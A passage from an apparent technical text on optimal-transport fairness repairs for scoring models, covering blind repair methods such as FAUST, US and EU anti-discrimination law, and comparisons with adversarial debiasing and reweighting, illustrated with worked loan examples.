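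The shortage of data gets worse as the number of features grows, and a faster computer would not help. Suppose features are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and a sample contains 1,000 people. With five features, the region within 0.1 of a given person on every feature has a volume of at most $0.2^5$, so the regions around all 1,000 people cover at most 32% of the space. At least 68% of the population therefore differ from everyone in the sample by more than 0.1 on some feature. With ten features, the figure is 99.99%. For $d \geq 3$ features, the average $W_1$ distance between a sample of size $n$ and a population with a density shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes 32 times as many people with five features and 1,024 times as many with ten.

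The repair for several classes mostly escapes this, although its scores also have many dimensions. It has only $k$ possible destinations, so the sample has to determine just a few bonuses per group. Xian and colleagues show that the excess disparity is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_a}} + \frac{k}{N_a}$$

for the smallest group, up to logarithms, where $N_a$ is the number of its members in the sample. Four times as much data roughly halves it, whatever the number of classes.

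Restricting the map also reduces the amount of data needed. Xu and Strohmer use affine maps, which shift, stretch and rotate each group until its means and covariances match those of the target. With five features, this requires estimating 20 numbers per group. The repair of income and savings above uses an affine map, and it achieves exact parity because both groups are normal. An affine repair doesn't change groups that have the same means and covariances but different shapes. Smoothness can help even in one dimension. In *Fairness with Continuous Optimal Transport*, Chiappa and Pacchiano (2021) replace the plan between samples with smooth functions in a penalty on scores, and get better results when data are scarce.

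### People who were not in the sample

An affine map can be applied to a new applicant, but the plan from the linear programme covers only the people in the sample. Solving the programme again for every application would be slow and would also change everyone else's repaired features. *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) instead extends each group's map from the sample to the whole space while preserving cyclical monotonicity.

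Let $\tilde x_j$ be the repaired position of sample member $j$. The method first finds a number $\psi_j$ for each member, so that everyone in the sample gets their own repaired position from the rule

$$\text{choose the } \tilde x_j \text{ with the largest } x \cdot \tilde x_j - \psi_j.$$

The same rule applies to a new person with features $x$, and it has the same form as the rule for several classes, with repaired people in place of corners. It divides the space into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same repaired features, so these features jump at the borders. A second step smooths the jumps without changing the result for anyone in the sample. De-Diego and colleagues choose the numbers that allow the most smoothing by solving a problem about cycles in a network. They solve it with an auction algorithm, which assigns items through simulated bidding.

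The smoothing can be very slight. Suppose a group's sample has two people, with values of 0.2 and 0.6 on a single feature, and the repair moves these values to 0.3 and 0.7. Under De-Diego and colleagues' formula, every new person below 0.412 gets 0.3 and every new person above 0.428 gets 0.7, so two applicants who differ by little more than 0.016 can get very different values. A straight line between the two known points would change the value much more gradually. The jumps are small in a dense sample, but samples with many features are rarely dense. The method is clearly useful in cross-validation, where a developer fits the repair on one part of the data and tests it on another. It assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the sample.

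### Whether the distances mean anything

A joint repair adds up squared differences in age, income and education as if they were comparable. The units then decide who is whose counterpart. Consider two people in each group:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Age 30, income $20,000 | Age 30, income $30,000 |
| Second person | Age 50, income $30,000 | Age 50, income $20,000 |

If income is in thousands of dollars, matching people of the same age has a transport cost of $100 + 100 = 200$, and matching people with the same income has a cost of $400 + 400 = 800$. The repair therefore matches by age and gives everyone an income of $25,000. If income is in hundreds of dollars, the cost of matching by age rises to 20,000, while the cost of matching by income stays at 800. The repair then matches by income and gives everyone an age of 40. Both repairs achieve exact parity, but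 the first removes all information about income and the second removes all information about age.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, but the units remain arbitrary because a single very high income can set the scale for the whole income feature. This doesn't affect the paper's repair, which uses ranks within each feature, and those are the same in any unit. The joint repair removes dependence between features, but its results depend on the units chosen.

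Unordered categories, such as occupations or marital statuses, have no obvious distance between them. Both *Certifying and removing disparate impact* and del Barrio and colleagues repair only ordered or numerical features. Del Barrio and colleagues' classifiers used five of the 14 attributes in the census data. Adding the other features back unrepaired may reveal the group again, but leaving them out loses any information they carry about the outcome. Averaging can also produce impossible values, such as one and a half children.

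The problem does not arise for class probabilities, because half the distance to a corner is the chance of a wrong decision. The Lipschitz bound suggests a similar standard for features, that a unit of distance should mean the same change in the probability of repaying for every feature. Applied fully, this standard puts two people with the same predicted probability at distance zero, so repairing the features becomes repairing the score. A dataset owner who does not know what others will predict with the data cannot use this standard and has to choose the units by judgement.

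## When the attribute may not be used at decision time

The standard repair uses an applicant's rank within their own group, so a bank or employer must know the group and use it in the decision. American law forbids employers from adjusting test scores this way, and lenders face a similar rule. If the group can't be used, matching by rank no longer works, and achieving parity reduces accuracy more.

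### A repair that Congress banned

From 1981, the United States Employment Service gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and sent their percentile scores to employers. It computed the percentiles separately for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else, a practice called within-group norming.

Norming gave someone in group $a$ with a raw score of $r$ the score $F_a(r)$. The optimal-transport repair also applies a function $Q^*$, which is the same for everyone and preserves order. Apart from ties, norming and repair therefore rank all applicants identically, and an employer with a fixed number of jobs would hire the same people under either. In the loan example, a raw score of 0.5 is at the 40th percentile of group A and the 80th percentile of group B. Norming gives scores of 40 and 80, and the repair gives 0.38 and 0.68.

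A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the test in 1989. It recommended continuing to use score adjustments, possibly within-group percentiles. Part of its argument was that the test predicted job performance only weakly, so a single ranking by raw score turned away capable minority workers more often than capable white ones. Critics objected that two people with the same answers got different scores because of their race.

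Congress sided with the critics in Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust candidates' test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban is in the section of the U.S. Code (1995) on unlawful employment practices. Its wording appears to cover total repair, both kinds of partial repair and a separate cut-off for each group. It is less clear whether a model's score for a résumé counts as a test.

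The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, and its implementing regulation bars creditors from considering race or sex. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race, so they might lack the attribute when they train a model as well as when they use it.

### Pressure from the other side

American law also gives employers a reason to care about gaps between groups. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black workers at a power plant challenged a requirement to have a diploma or pass tests. Although the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants and the company had not shown that the diploma or tests measured ability to do the job. Lawyers call this kind of liability disparate impact.

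According to a document from the EEOC, the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, a worker must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Similarly, under the 1978 hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer justifies it.

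The 1991 Act both wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute and banned norming. An employer whose test has an unjustified impact can replace the test but cannot correct its scores by group. Discarding the results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better.

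Federal pressure to close gaps has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines continued this shift. None of these steps repealed the statute, so workers can still sue, and section 106 is unchanged. American employers therefore face less risk of federal action over a gap than before, but a group-specific correction is still as legally risky as it was.

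European Union law separates access to sensitive data from its use in decisions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity or health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This lets a developer use the data to fit or audit a repair, but it does not authorise different treatment of individuals.

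Equality law governs the use of a sensitive attribute in decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about automatic preferences. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it ended the use of sex in setting insurance premiums.

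Some scholars defend group-specific repair. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2020) proposes a transport repair of adjustable strength and argues that a decision-maker can set the strength to suit the legal context, since the law gives more weight to equal treatment of individuals in some settings and to equality between groups in others. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) argue that hiding the attribute from the decision rule is worse than using it. In their simulations, methods that hid it gave a poorer balance of accuracy and parity and treated members of the same group differently for irrelevant reasons. The strongest reply is that someone who loses a job or loan to a person with a lower score can point to a line of code in which their race or sex made the difference.

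### Why guessing the group fails

The restriction can't be avoided by guessing each applicant's group from the other features and applying the standard repair to the guess. Generali Lince and colleagues give counterexamples that show why.

In one example, two groups are equally large, and the only feature is a score that equals the best prediction. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 1, and between 0.5 and 1 in group 2. Anyone who scores below 0.5 must therefore belong to group 1. Above 0.5, group 2 is twice as common as group 1, so it is the best guess.

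The standard repair would raise a score of $x$ in group 1 to $0.25 + 0.75x$ and lower one in group 2 to $1.5x - 0.5$. With guessed groups, everyone above 0.5 gets the second formula, including half of group 1, whose scores should have been raised. A cut-off of 0.625 on the new scores then accepts 25% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. These are the same people the bank would accept with a cut-off of 0.75 on the original scores, so the repair does not reduce the gap.

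Making the scores independent of the guessed group does not make them independent of the true group either. In another counterexample, a rule's scores are exactly independent of the guessed group, yet 40% of one true group and 60% of the other score in the lower half of the range.

The failure also occurs in real data. On US census records, where the task was to predict age and the attribute was sex, a repair based on the guessed sex left 85% of the Wasserstein distance between men and women. Averaging the two groups' maps, weighted by the estimated probability of each sex, increased the distance to 110% of its original value.

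We can construct a blind rule that achieves parity by first setting aside the part of the score distribution that the two groups share. In the first counterexample, half of group 1 has scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, as does all of group 2. Any blind rule treats that half of group 1 the same as a matching half of group 2, so we can set both halves aside. This leaves half of group 1, with scores spread evenly below 0.5, and half of group 2, with scores spread evenly above 0.5. The rule achieves parity exactly when it gives these two remaining halves the same distribution of outputs.

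The way to do this with the smallest increase in squared error is to pair each score $x$ below 0.5 with $x + 0.5$ and move both to a common value. Three quarters of all applicants score above 0.5, so the common value lies three quarters of the way from the lower score to the upper one. The rule therefore adds 0.375 to scores below 0.5 and subtracts 0.125 from the others, which spreads both groups evenly between 0.375 and 0.875. The squared error rises by 0.047, compared with 0.021 for the standard repair. The rule also changes the order of people within group 1. For example, a score of 0.45 rises to 0.825, while a score of 0.6 falls to 0.475.

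### Transport from a plane to a line

Divol and Gaucher solved the general problem for two groups and squared error. They describe each person by two numbers. One is the best prediction from the features alone, $\eta(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. The other is a signed group probability,

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(A = 1 \mid x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(A = 2 \mid x)}{p_2}.$$

It is positive for features more common in group 1, negative for features more common in group 2, and zero for features equally common in both. Each person is a point in a plane, and the repair must map that point to a single score on a line.

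As in the counterexample, cancelling the overlap leaves a surplus of group 1 where $\Delta > 0$ and a surplus of group 2 where $\Delta < 0$. The rule must give both surpluses the same distribution. Moving a surplus person from a best prediction of $h$ to a score of $y$ costs

$$\frac{(h - y)^2}{|d|},$$

where $d$ is the person's signed group probability. The division by $|d|$ accounts for people outside the surplus. If $|d|$ is small, most people with these features belong to the overlap, but the rule cannot distinguish them and has to move them all.

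The target is again a barycenter, now with this cost. If the plan pairs a point $(h_1, d_1)$ with a point $(h_2, d_2)$, their common score is

$$y = h_1 + \frac{|d_1|}{|d_1| + |d_2|}\,(h_2 - h_1),$$

and the pair adds $(h_1 - h_2)^2/(|d_1| + |d_2|)$ to the cost. The points no longer lie on a line, so sorting does not find the best pairing, and there is generally no formula for it. If the features do reveal the group, $|d|$ is $1/p_1$ in group 1 and $1/p_2$ in group 2. The common score is then $p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2$, as in the standard repair.

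For example, suppose a bank has 12 applicants from each group and knows only the district where each of them lives.

| District | Group 1 | Group 2 | Best prediction | Signed group probability | Blind repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mill | 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Park | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Dock | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

Each district has a surplus of two people from one group. The best plan pairs Hill with Dock and Mill with Park, and six people from each group end up with each score. Residents of Hill and Park are equally likely to repay, but Hill's score falls to 0.33 and Park's only to 0.73. The one member of group 2 who lives in Hill loses as much as each of the three neighbours from group 1, although group 2 originally had the lower average.

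The blind repair adds 0.056 to the squared error. A repair that used the group and broke ties by lottery would add 0.015. At a threshold of 0.5, 20% of the bank's decisions are wrong without a parity requirement, 23% with the best attribute-aware rule and 30% with the blind repair.

Divol and Gaucher prove that the best blind rule exists and is unique if neither surplus puts any mass on a curve that assigns one best prediction to each value of $\Delta$. Four districts do not meet this condition, but the best plan here happens to work without a lottery.

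They also prove that if the original predictions violate parity and nobody's features reveal their group with certainty, no blind rule with parity can keep everyone in order within their group. If one did, a person's new score would determine their original prediction through some function. This function would be the same for both groups, because the same features occur in both. Since the new scores are independent of the group, the original predictions would be too, which contradicts the assumption that they violate parity.

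Exact parity can add substantial error to a blind rule even when the groups hardly differ. In the earlier city with two districts, 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners repay. If 51% of one group and 49% of the other live in the north, a blind rule can achieve parity only by treating both districts identically. Its best option is to give everyone the average score, which adds 0.0225 to the squared error. An attribute-aware lottery would add 0.00045, a fiftieth as much. If the shares were exactly equal, neither rule would have to change anything. Allowing a small disparity therefore reduces the error of a blind rule much more than that of an attribute-aware one.

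### When one score does not suit every threshold

With the standard repair, a bank whose costs change can keep the repaired scores and move its threshold. This is not always possible with a blind repair.

As before, let a bad loan cost $y$ and a refused good borrower cost $1 - y$. Divol and Gaucher show that, under the same condition, the best blind classifier with equal acceptance rates accepts an applicant when

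$$\eta(x) \ge y + k\,\Delta(x),$$

where the number $k$ makes the acceptance rates equal. In the plane, this is a straight line with the accepted applicants on one side. When $y$ rises, the line moves and can also tilt, because $k$ changes.

In the example of the four districts, the best rule for $y = 0.5$ accepts Mill and Park, with $k = 0.35$. Hill would need a best prediction of 0.85 and has only 0.8. For $y = 0.65$, the best rule accepts Hill and Park and refuses Mill, with $k = 0.12$. The higher $y$ makes the bank more cautious about bad loans, yet the threshold for Hill drops from 0.85 to 0.77. Mill has twice as many residents as Hill, so the bank gains more by lending there when $y$ is low. At $y = 0.65$, a loan in Mill is barely worthwhile, so the bank does better by lending in Hill, which is smaller but safer.

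No single score can reproduce both decisions, because raising a threshold never admits anyone new. With a threshold of 0.65, the blind repair still accepts Mill and Park. The expected cost for the 24 applicants is then 3.48, compared with 3.28 for accepting Hill and Park.

Divol and Gaucher call a problem nested if anyone the best classifier refuses at one threshold $y$ is also refused at every higher threshold. Under their condition, thresholding the best blind regression at $y$ gives the best blind classifier for every $y$ exactly when the problem is nested. Attribute-aware problems are always nested, but blind ones may not be, so a bank that needs a blind rule for one known threshold should compute the classifier directly.

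### An algorithm for blind repair

Two earlier methods approximate the blind optimum. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, restrict the scores to a grid of evenly spaced values and let the rule choose among them at random. Parity then means that every group receives each value equally often, within a chosen tolerance. Each value has a bonus or penalty that depends on the person's estimated group probabilities, and the rule favours values with a high bonus and a small squared distance from the best prediction. The algorithm, FairReg, learns these bonuses and penalties from one person at a time, without their outcomes or true groups, and can handle more than two groups. If the best prediction and group probabilities are known, the excess error and the violation of parity both shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where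 $T$ is the number of people the algorithm has processed.

FRAPPÉ (Țifrea et al., 2024) trains a small neural network to add a correction to each score, with a penalty on the difference between the groups.

FAUST, the method of Generali Lince and colleagues, computes the transport plan instead. It works for two groups and allows partial repair, with a weight $\kappa$ on the remaining disparity:

1. One model estimates the best prediction for each person in a sample, and another estimates the probability of each group. From these, FAUST computes $\Delta$.
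2. It separates people with positive $\Delta$ from people with negative $\Delta$ and weights each of them by $|\Delta|$, scaled so that each side has a total weight of 1. These weighted samples stand for the two surpluses.
3. It computes a cost for every pair of people from opposite sides and finds the cheapest plan with a linear programme. For the $W_2^2$ penalty, the cost is

$$\frac{\kappa\,(h_1 - h_2)^2}{1 + \kappa(|d_1| + |d_2|)}.$$

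4. It moves the two members of each pair towards each other until the gap is $(h_1 - h_2)/(1 + \kappa(|d_1| + |d_2|))$. Anyone with several partners gets a weighted average of the results, and people with a $\Delta$ of almost zero keep their scores.
5. It trains a random forest to predict the new score from the best prediction and $\Delta$, so that the repair also works for people outside the sample.

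Within a pair, each person moves in proportion to their own $|\Delta|$. People whose features strongly suggest a group, like the residents of Hill, move furthest. In the attribute-aware case every gap shrinks by the same fraction, but here the gaps between people with more revealing features shrink more. FAUST can also use the total variation penalty.

Generali Lince and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets. One covers 20,649 students at American law schools, with first-year grades as the outcome and white or non-white as the attribute. The other is the data on crime in American communities used earlier. The table shows the strictest setting of each method, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Both measures are relative to an unrepaired linear model, and the distance is the Wasserstein distance between the groups.

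| Method | Law school: squared error | Distance left | Communities: squared error | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, blind | 1.05 | 11% | 1.90 | 9% |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 41% | 2.00 | 17% |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 68% | 2.37 | 35% |
| Standard repair, guessed group | 1.03 | 37% | 1.71 | 23% |
| Standard repair, true group | 1.03 | 11% | 1.64 | 13% |

Among the blind methods, FAUST leaves the smallest distance on both datasets. But FairReg does slightly better on the largest gap at any threshold, leaving 13% and 16% of the original gap, compared with 14% and 18% for FAUST. It is also uncertain which of the two is more accurate on the communities data, because FairReg had the lower squared error, 0.043 against 0.045, in a second set of runs with the same kind of model.

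The relative errors make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. On the communities data, the unrepaired model has a squared error of 0.022, and predicting the same crime rate everywhere gives 0.055. FAUST's error is 0.045, so it loses about 70% of the model's advantage over a constant prediction. On the law school data, the unrepaired error is about 0.009 and a constant prediction gives 0.0101, so a 5% rise in error also removes a substantial part of the advantage. FRAPPÉ's error in the second set of runs was 0.025, far worse than the constant prediction's.

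The blind repair relies on both of its models. When Generali Lince and colleagues added noise to the group probabilities, FAUST corrected too little and disparity returned, while accuracy hardly changed. Noise in the predictions had the opposite effect. In simulations where the features contained little information about the group, the strict version pushed all scores towards the average and lost much of its accuracy. The city with shares of 51% and 49% suggests that this loss comes largely from requiring exact parity and would not disappear with a better algorithm.

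Fitting FAUST took 31 seconds on the law school data and 0.35 seconds on the communities data. FairReg took 110 and 9.8 seconds, and FRAPPÉ took less than a quarter of a second on each. FAUST's running time grows from 15 seconds for 10,000 people to 45 minutes for 50,000, but averaging plans over small random batches avoids this. With batches of 500, computing the plans for 200,000 simulated people took about four seconds, and error and disparity were almost the same as with batches of 10,000.

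### Whether a blind rule avoids the legal objection

A blind rule does not use race or sex as an input, so it may comply with a narrow reading of section 106. But FAUST estimates the probability that each applicant belongs to a group and moves the score in proportion to the difference between that estimate and the group's share of the population. Divol and Gaucher conclude that the best blind rule indirectly implements disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait. A refused applicant from Hill could show that someone from Park with the same chance of repaying got a loan, and that the only relevant difference between the districts was their racial make-up.

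American courts have not ruled on such an algorithm, and their decisions on school admissions support arguments on both sides. When the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, it repeated an old principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". In the same year, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's plan to reserve places for the best students of each middle school, although critics said its purpose was racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024. The Virginia plan, like the Texas law on the top tenth of each class, applies one criterion to everyone and does not estimate anyone's race. FAUST is harder to defend on that ground, because an estimate of the sensitive attribute is one of its two inputs.

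The best blind rule is unique under Divol and Gaucher's condition, so a network that reached it through a training penalty would give every applicant the same score as an ideal version of FAUST, without ever calculating a group probability. Because the decisions would be identical, a court that accepted only one of the two methods would be basing its ruling on the code. If the court looked at purpose instead, it would have reason to object to both, because the developer chose each of them to change the results for a racial group.

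In the European Union, estimating a sensitive attribute may itself count as processing sensitive data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, can receive the same protection as the trait. A bank that computes the probability of an applicant's ethnicity for every decision may therefore need a legal basis for the estimate as well as for treating applicants differently.

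The blind rule's legal advantage is therefore uncertain. The rule is also less accurate than the standard repair, and it can lower the scores of strong applicants from the group it is meant to help. It makes most sense when the bank does not know the attribute at decision time. When the bank knows the attribute but the law forbids using it, replacing the attribute with an estimate mainly makes the different treatment harder to see.

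## Comparison with adversarial training and reweighting

Adversarial training and reweighting are two well-known alternatives to transport for a developer who wants a model that does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict the group from the scores. Reweighting changes how much each person in the training data counts. Both methods need the attribute during training but not afterwards.

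### A second network that predicts the group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, call the first network the predictor and the second the adversary. The predictor turns features into a score. The adversary receives only the score and estimates the probability of each group. Both learn at the same time. The adversary's weights change so as to lower its loss $L_A$, while the predictor's weights $W$ change so as to lower its own loss $L_P$ and raise $L_A$. At each step, the predictor moves against the direction

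$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A.$$

The first term is the gradient used in ordinary training. The last term pushes the scores towards values that reveal less about the group, with strength $\alpha$. The middle term removes the part of the ordinary gradient that is parallel to the adversary's gradient. Suppose the gradients of $L_P$ and $L_A$ are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and $\alpha = 1$. Without the middle term, the update direction would be $(1, 1)$, and a step in the opposite direction would improve the adversary's predictions. With the middle term, the update direction is $(-1, 1)$, and a step in the opposite direction makes the adversary's predictions worse.

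In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the group $r$ is 0 or 1 and a feature $u$ is normal with mean $r$. Ordinary logistic regression gave the score $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adversarial training changed the score to $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. This score depends only on $u - r$, the difference between a person's feature and their group's mean, which has the same distribution in both groups. It therefore ranks people in the same order as a transport repair would. Computing it requires each person's group, so adversarial training does not make a model attribute-blind unless the developer withholds the attribute from the predictor.

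The guarantee compares the adversary's loss with the entropy $H(A)$, which is the log loss of someone who knows only the groups' shares. For two equally large groups it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. If the score depended on the group, the best possible adversary would achieve a loss below $H(A)$, so strong demographic parity holds if it cannot. Zhang and colleagues also prove that training ends in such a state if it converges and the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet these conditions.

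### What a weak adversary leaves behind

The guarantee requires the best possible adversary. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) object in *OT-FairBoost* that adversarial training ensures fairness only to the extent that the trained adversary can detect the remaining dependence. A linear adversary, for instance, detects only a difference in averages. In the earlier example where both groups average 0.5, a logistic regression that predicts the group from the score does no better than chance, even though any threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 accepts a fifth of one group and all of the other.

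Even with a perfect adversary, a loss close to $H(A)$ is weak evidence of parity. Suppose a bank accepts 43% of one group and 57% of another of equal size, and the adversary sees only the decisions. Its lowest possible loss is 0.683, just 1.4% below the 0.693 it could achieve without seeing them. A developer monitoring the loss during training could easily mistake this difference for noise and miss the gap of 14 percentage points in acceptance rates.

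Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US census income data, aiming for equalised odds instead of demographic parity. Equalised odds requires equal acceptance rates among people with the same true outcome, so the adversary also received the outcome. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Among low earners, the error rate rose from 2% to 6% for women and fell from 9% to 7% for men. Among high earners, it stayed at 45% for women and rose from 37% to 43% for men. The error rates were then nearly equal between women and men, but the model still predicted high incomes for 12% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.54.

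Training at first settled in poor solutions, so Zhang and colleagues increased $\alpha$ with the square root of the number of steps while reducing the step size. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

### A loss that stops at its limit

The adversary's best estimate for a score $r$ is the true probability of each group among people with that score. Its expected log loss is then

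$$H(A) - \sum_a p_a \int \log \frac{d\mu_a}{d\bar\mu} \, d\mu_a,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the pooled distribution of all scores. The sum is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, weighted by the groups' shares. By raising the adversary's loss, the predictor lowers this divergence.

Like total variation, the divergence takes no account of how far apart the scores are. Take again two equally large groups, one with scores spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.42 and the other with the same distribution shifted upwards:

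| Shift of group 1 | Best adversary's log loss | Divergence | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the groups do not overlap, the best adversary is always right, and moving the groups closer together doesn't change its loss. The predictor then gets almost no information about which way to move the scores. To see this, write the adversary's estimate for group 1 as $D(r) = \sigma(f(r))$. For a member of group 1, the derivative of its loss with respect to the score is

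$$-(1 - D(r))\, f'(r),$$

and the first factor vanishes as the adversary becomes certain. With a shift of 0.20, take $f(r) = k(r - 0.51)$ and someone who scores 0.61. For $k = 10$, the derivative has a size of 2.7. For $k = 100$, which separates the groups far better, it is 0.0045, about 600 times smaller. An adversary that has learned too well can therefore stall the predictor, while one that has learned too little misses part of the dependence. The middle term of the update does not solve this, since it only stops the predictor from making the adversary's task easier.

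### An adversary with a limited slope

A different kind of adversary measures $W_1$. It assigns each score a number $f(r)$ instead of a probability, and the slope of $f$ may not exceed 1 in either direction. Researchers call such a function a critic. Its aim is to make the average of $f$ in group 1 exceed the average in group 0 by as much as possible. According to Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance:

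$$W_1(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \max_{|f'| \le 1} \Big( E[f(R) \mid A = 1] - E[f(R) \mid A = 0] \Big).$$

No critic can exceed $W_1$. If the best transport plan pairs a score $x$ in group 0 with a score $y$ in group 1, then $f(y) - f(x) \le |x - y|$ because of the slope limit, and averaging over all pairs gives $W_1$ on the right. To find a critic that reaches this value, integrate by parts. The difference between the averages becomes

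$$\int_0^1 f'(t)\,\big(F_0(t) - F_1(t)\big)\, dt.$$

The integral is largest when the slope is 1 wherever group 1 has the higher acceptance rate and −1 wherever group 0 does. It then equals the average gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds, which is $W_1$.

For the shifted groups in the table, $f(r) = r$ is an optimal critic, and its value equals the shift. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the gradient on the scores has the same size however far apart the groups are.

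In practice the critic is another neural network, and developers limit its slope by clipping its weights or penalising steep slopes. Every valid critic gives a lower bound on the distance, so a badly trained one underestimates it. A linear critic misses the same differences between groups as a linear adversary. A critic is unnecessary for single scores, because sorting gives the exact distance and its gradient. It is useful for outputs with many dimensions, such as the text representations that Leteno and colleagues made less dependent on gender.

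### Balancing the training labels

Reweighting leaves the model and its loss alone and changes the influence of each training case. A person in group $a$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a, y) = \frac{p(a)\, p(y)}{p(a, y)},$$

the share that this combination would have if group and outcome were independent, divided by its actual share. Suppose that a bank trains a model on 60 past borrowers from group A, of whom 36 repaid, and 40 from group B, of whom 12 repaid. Overall, 48% repaid. The weight for people in group A who repaid is $0.6 \times 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8$.

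| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Group B, repaid | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

After weighting, the groups still count as 60 and 40 people, but 48% of each have repaid. If the training software cannot handle weights, the bank can draw people at random in these proportions instead.

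Reweighting makes the training labels independent of the group, but not the predictions. Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a steady job. In both groups, three quarters of the people who repaid have one, compared with a quarter of those who defaulted. In total, 33 of the 60 people in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B have a steady job. A model trained on this data gives people with a steady job a score of 0.735 and everyone else 0.235. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts 55% of group A and 40% of group B. Reweighting changes neither the scores nor the acceptance rates, because the weighted data contain the same total number of people with each combination of job and outcome as the original data.

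Reweighting does change the scores if the model is also allowed to use the group as an input. Before reweighting, people with a steady job score 0.82 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and the others score 0.33 and 0.13. Afterwards, the scores are 0.735 and 0.235 in both groups. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 0.30 to 0.07, but the acceptance rates at a threshold of 0.5 are still 55% and 40%. The model satisfies parity on the weighted data, where 49% of each group have a steady job, but not on the bank's actual applicants, who are unweighted.

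Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) point out in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that a model trained on balanced data can still be unfair on the original population, because the features depend on the group.

### Weights compared with transport

The loan example with 100 applicants, in which 62% of group A and 38% of group B would repay, shows how reweighting differs from a transport repair when both may use the group. An ideal model trained on weighted data multiplies each applicant's odds of repaying by the ratio of their group's two weights, which is 0.67 in group A and 1.80 in group B.

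| Rank within the group | Group A, reweighted | Group B, reweighted | Transport repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.224 | 0.166 | 0.22 |
| Second fifth | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.38 |
| Middle fifth | 0.503 | 0.545 | 0.52 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.68 |
| Highest fifth | 0.859 | 0.807 | 0.82 |

The average gap in acceptance rates falls from 24 points to 6.6, a large drop for a method that doesn't use the distribution of the scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank happens to accept 60% of both groups, but at 0.52 it accepts 40% of group A and 60% of group B, and at 0.7 it accepts 40% of group A and 20% of group B. One factor per group can shift the scores but cannot make two distributions of different shapes match.

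Other weights can guarantee parity at a chosen threshold. Zeng and colleagues start from the group cut-offs that give the most accurate decisions under parity. If the cut-off for a group is $h_a$, they multiply the number of people who repaid by $1 - h_a$ and the number who defaulted by $h_a$, apart from a constant for each group. The best model for the new data accepts someone with repayment probability $\eta$ when

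$$(1 - h_a)\, \eta > h_a (1 - \eta),$$

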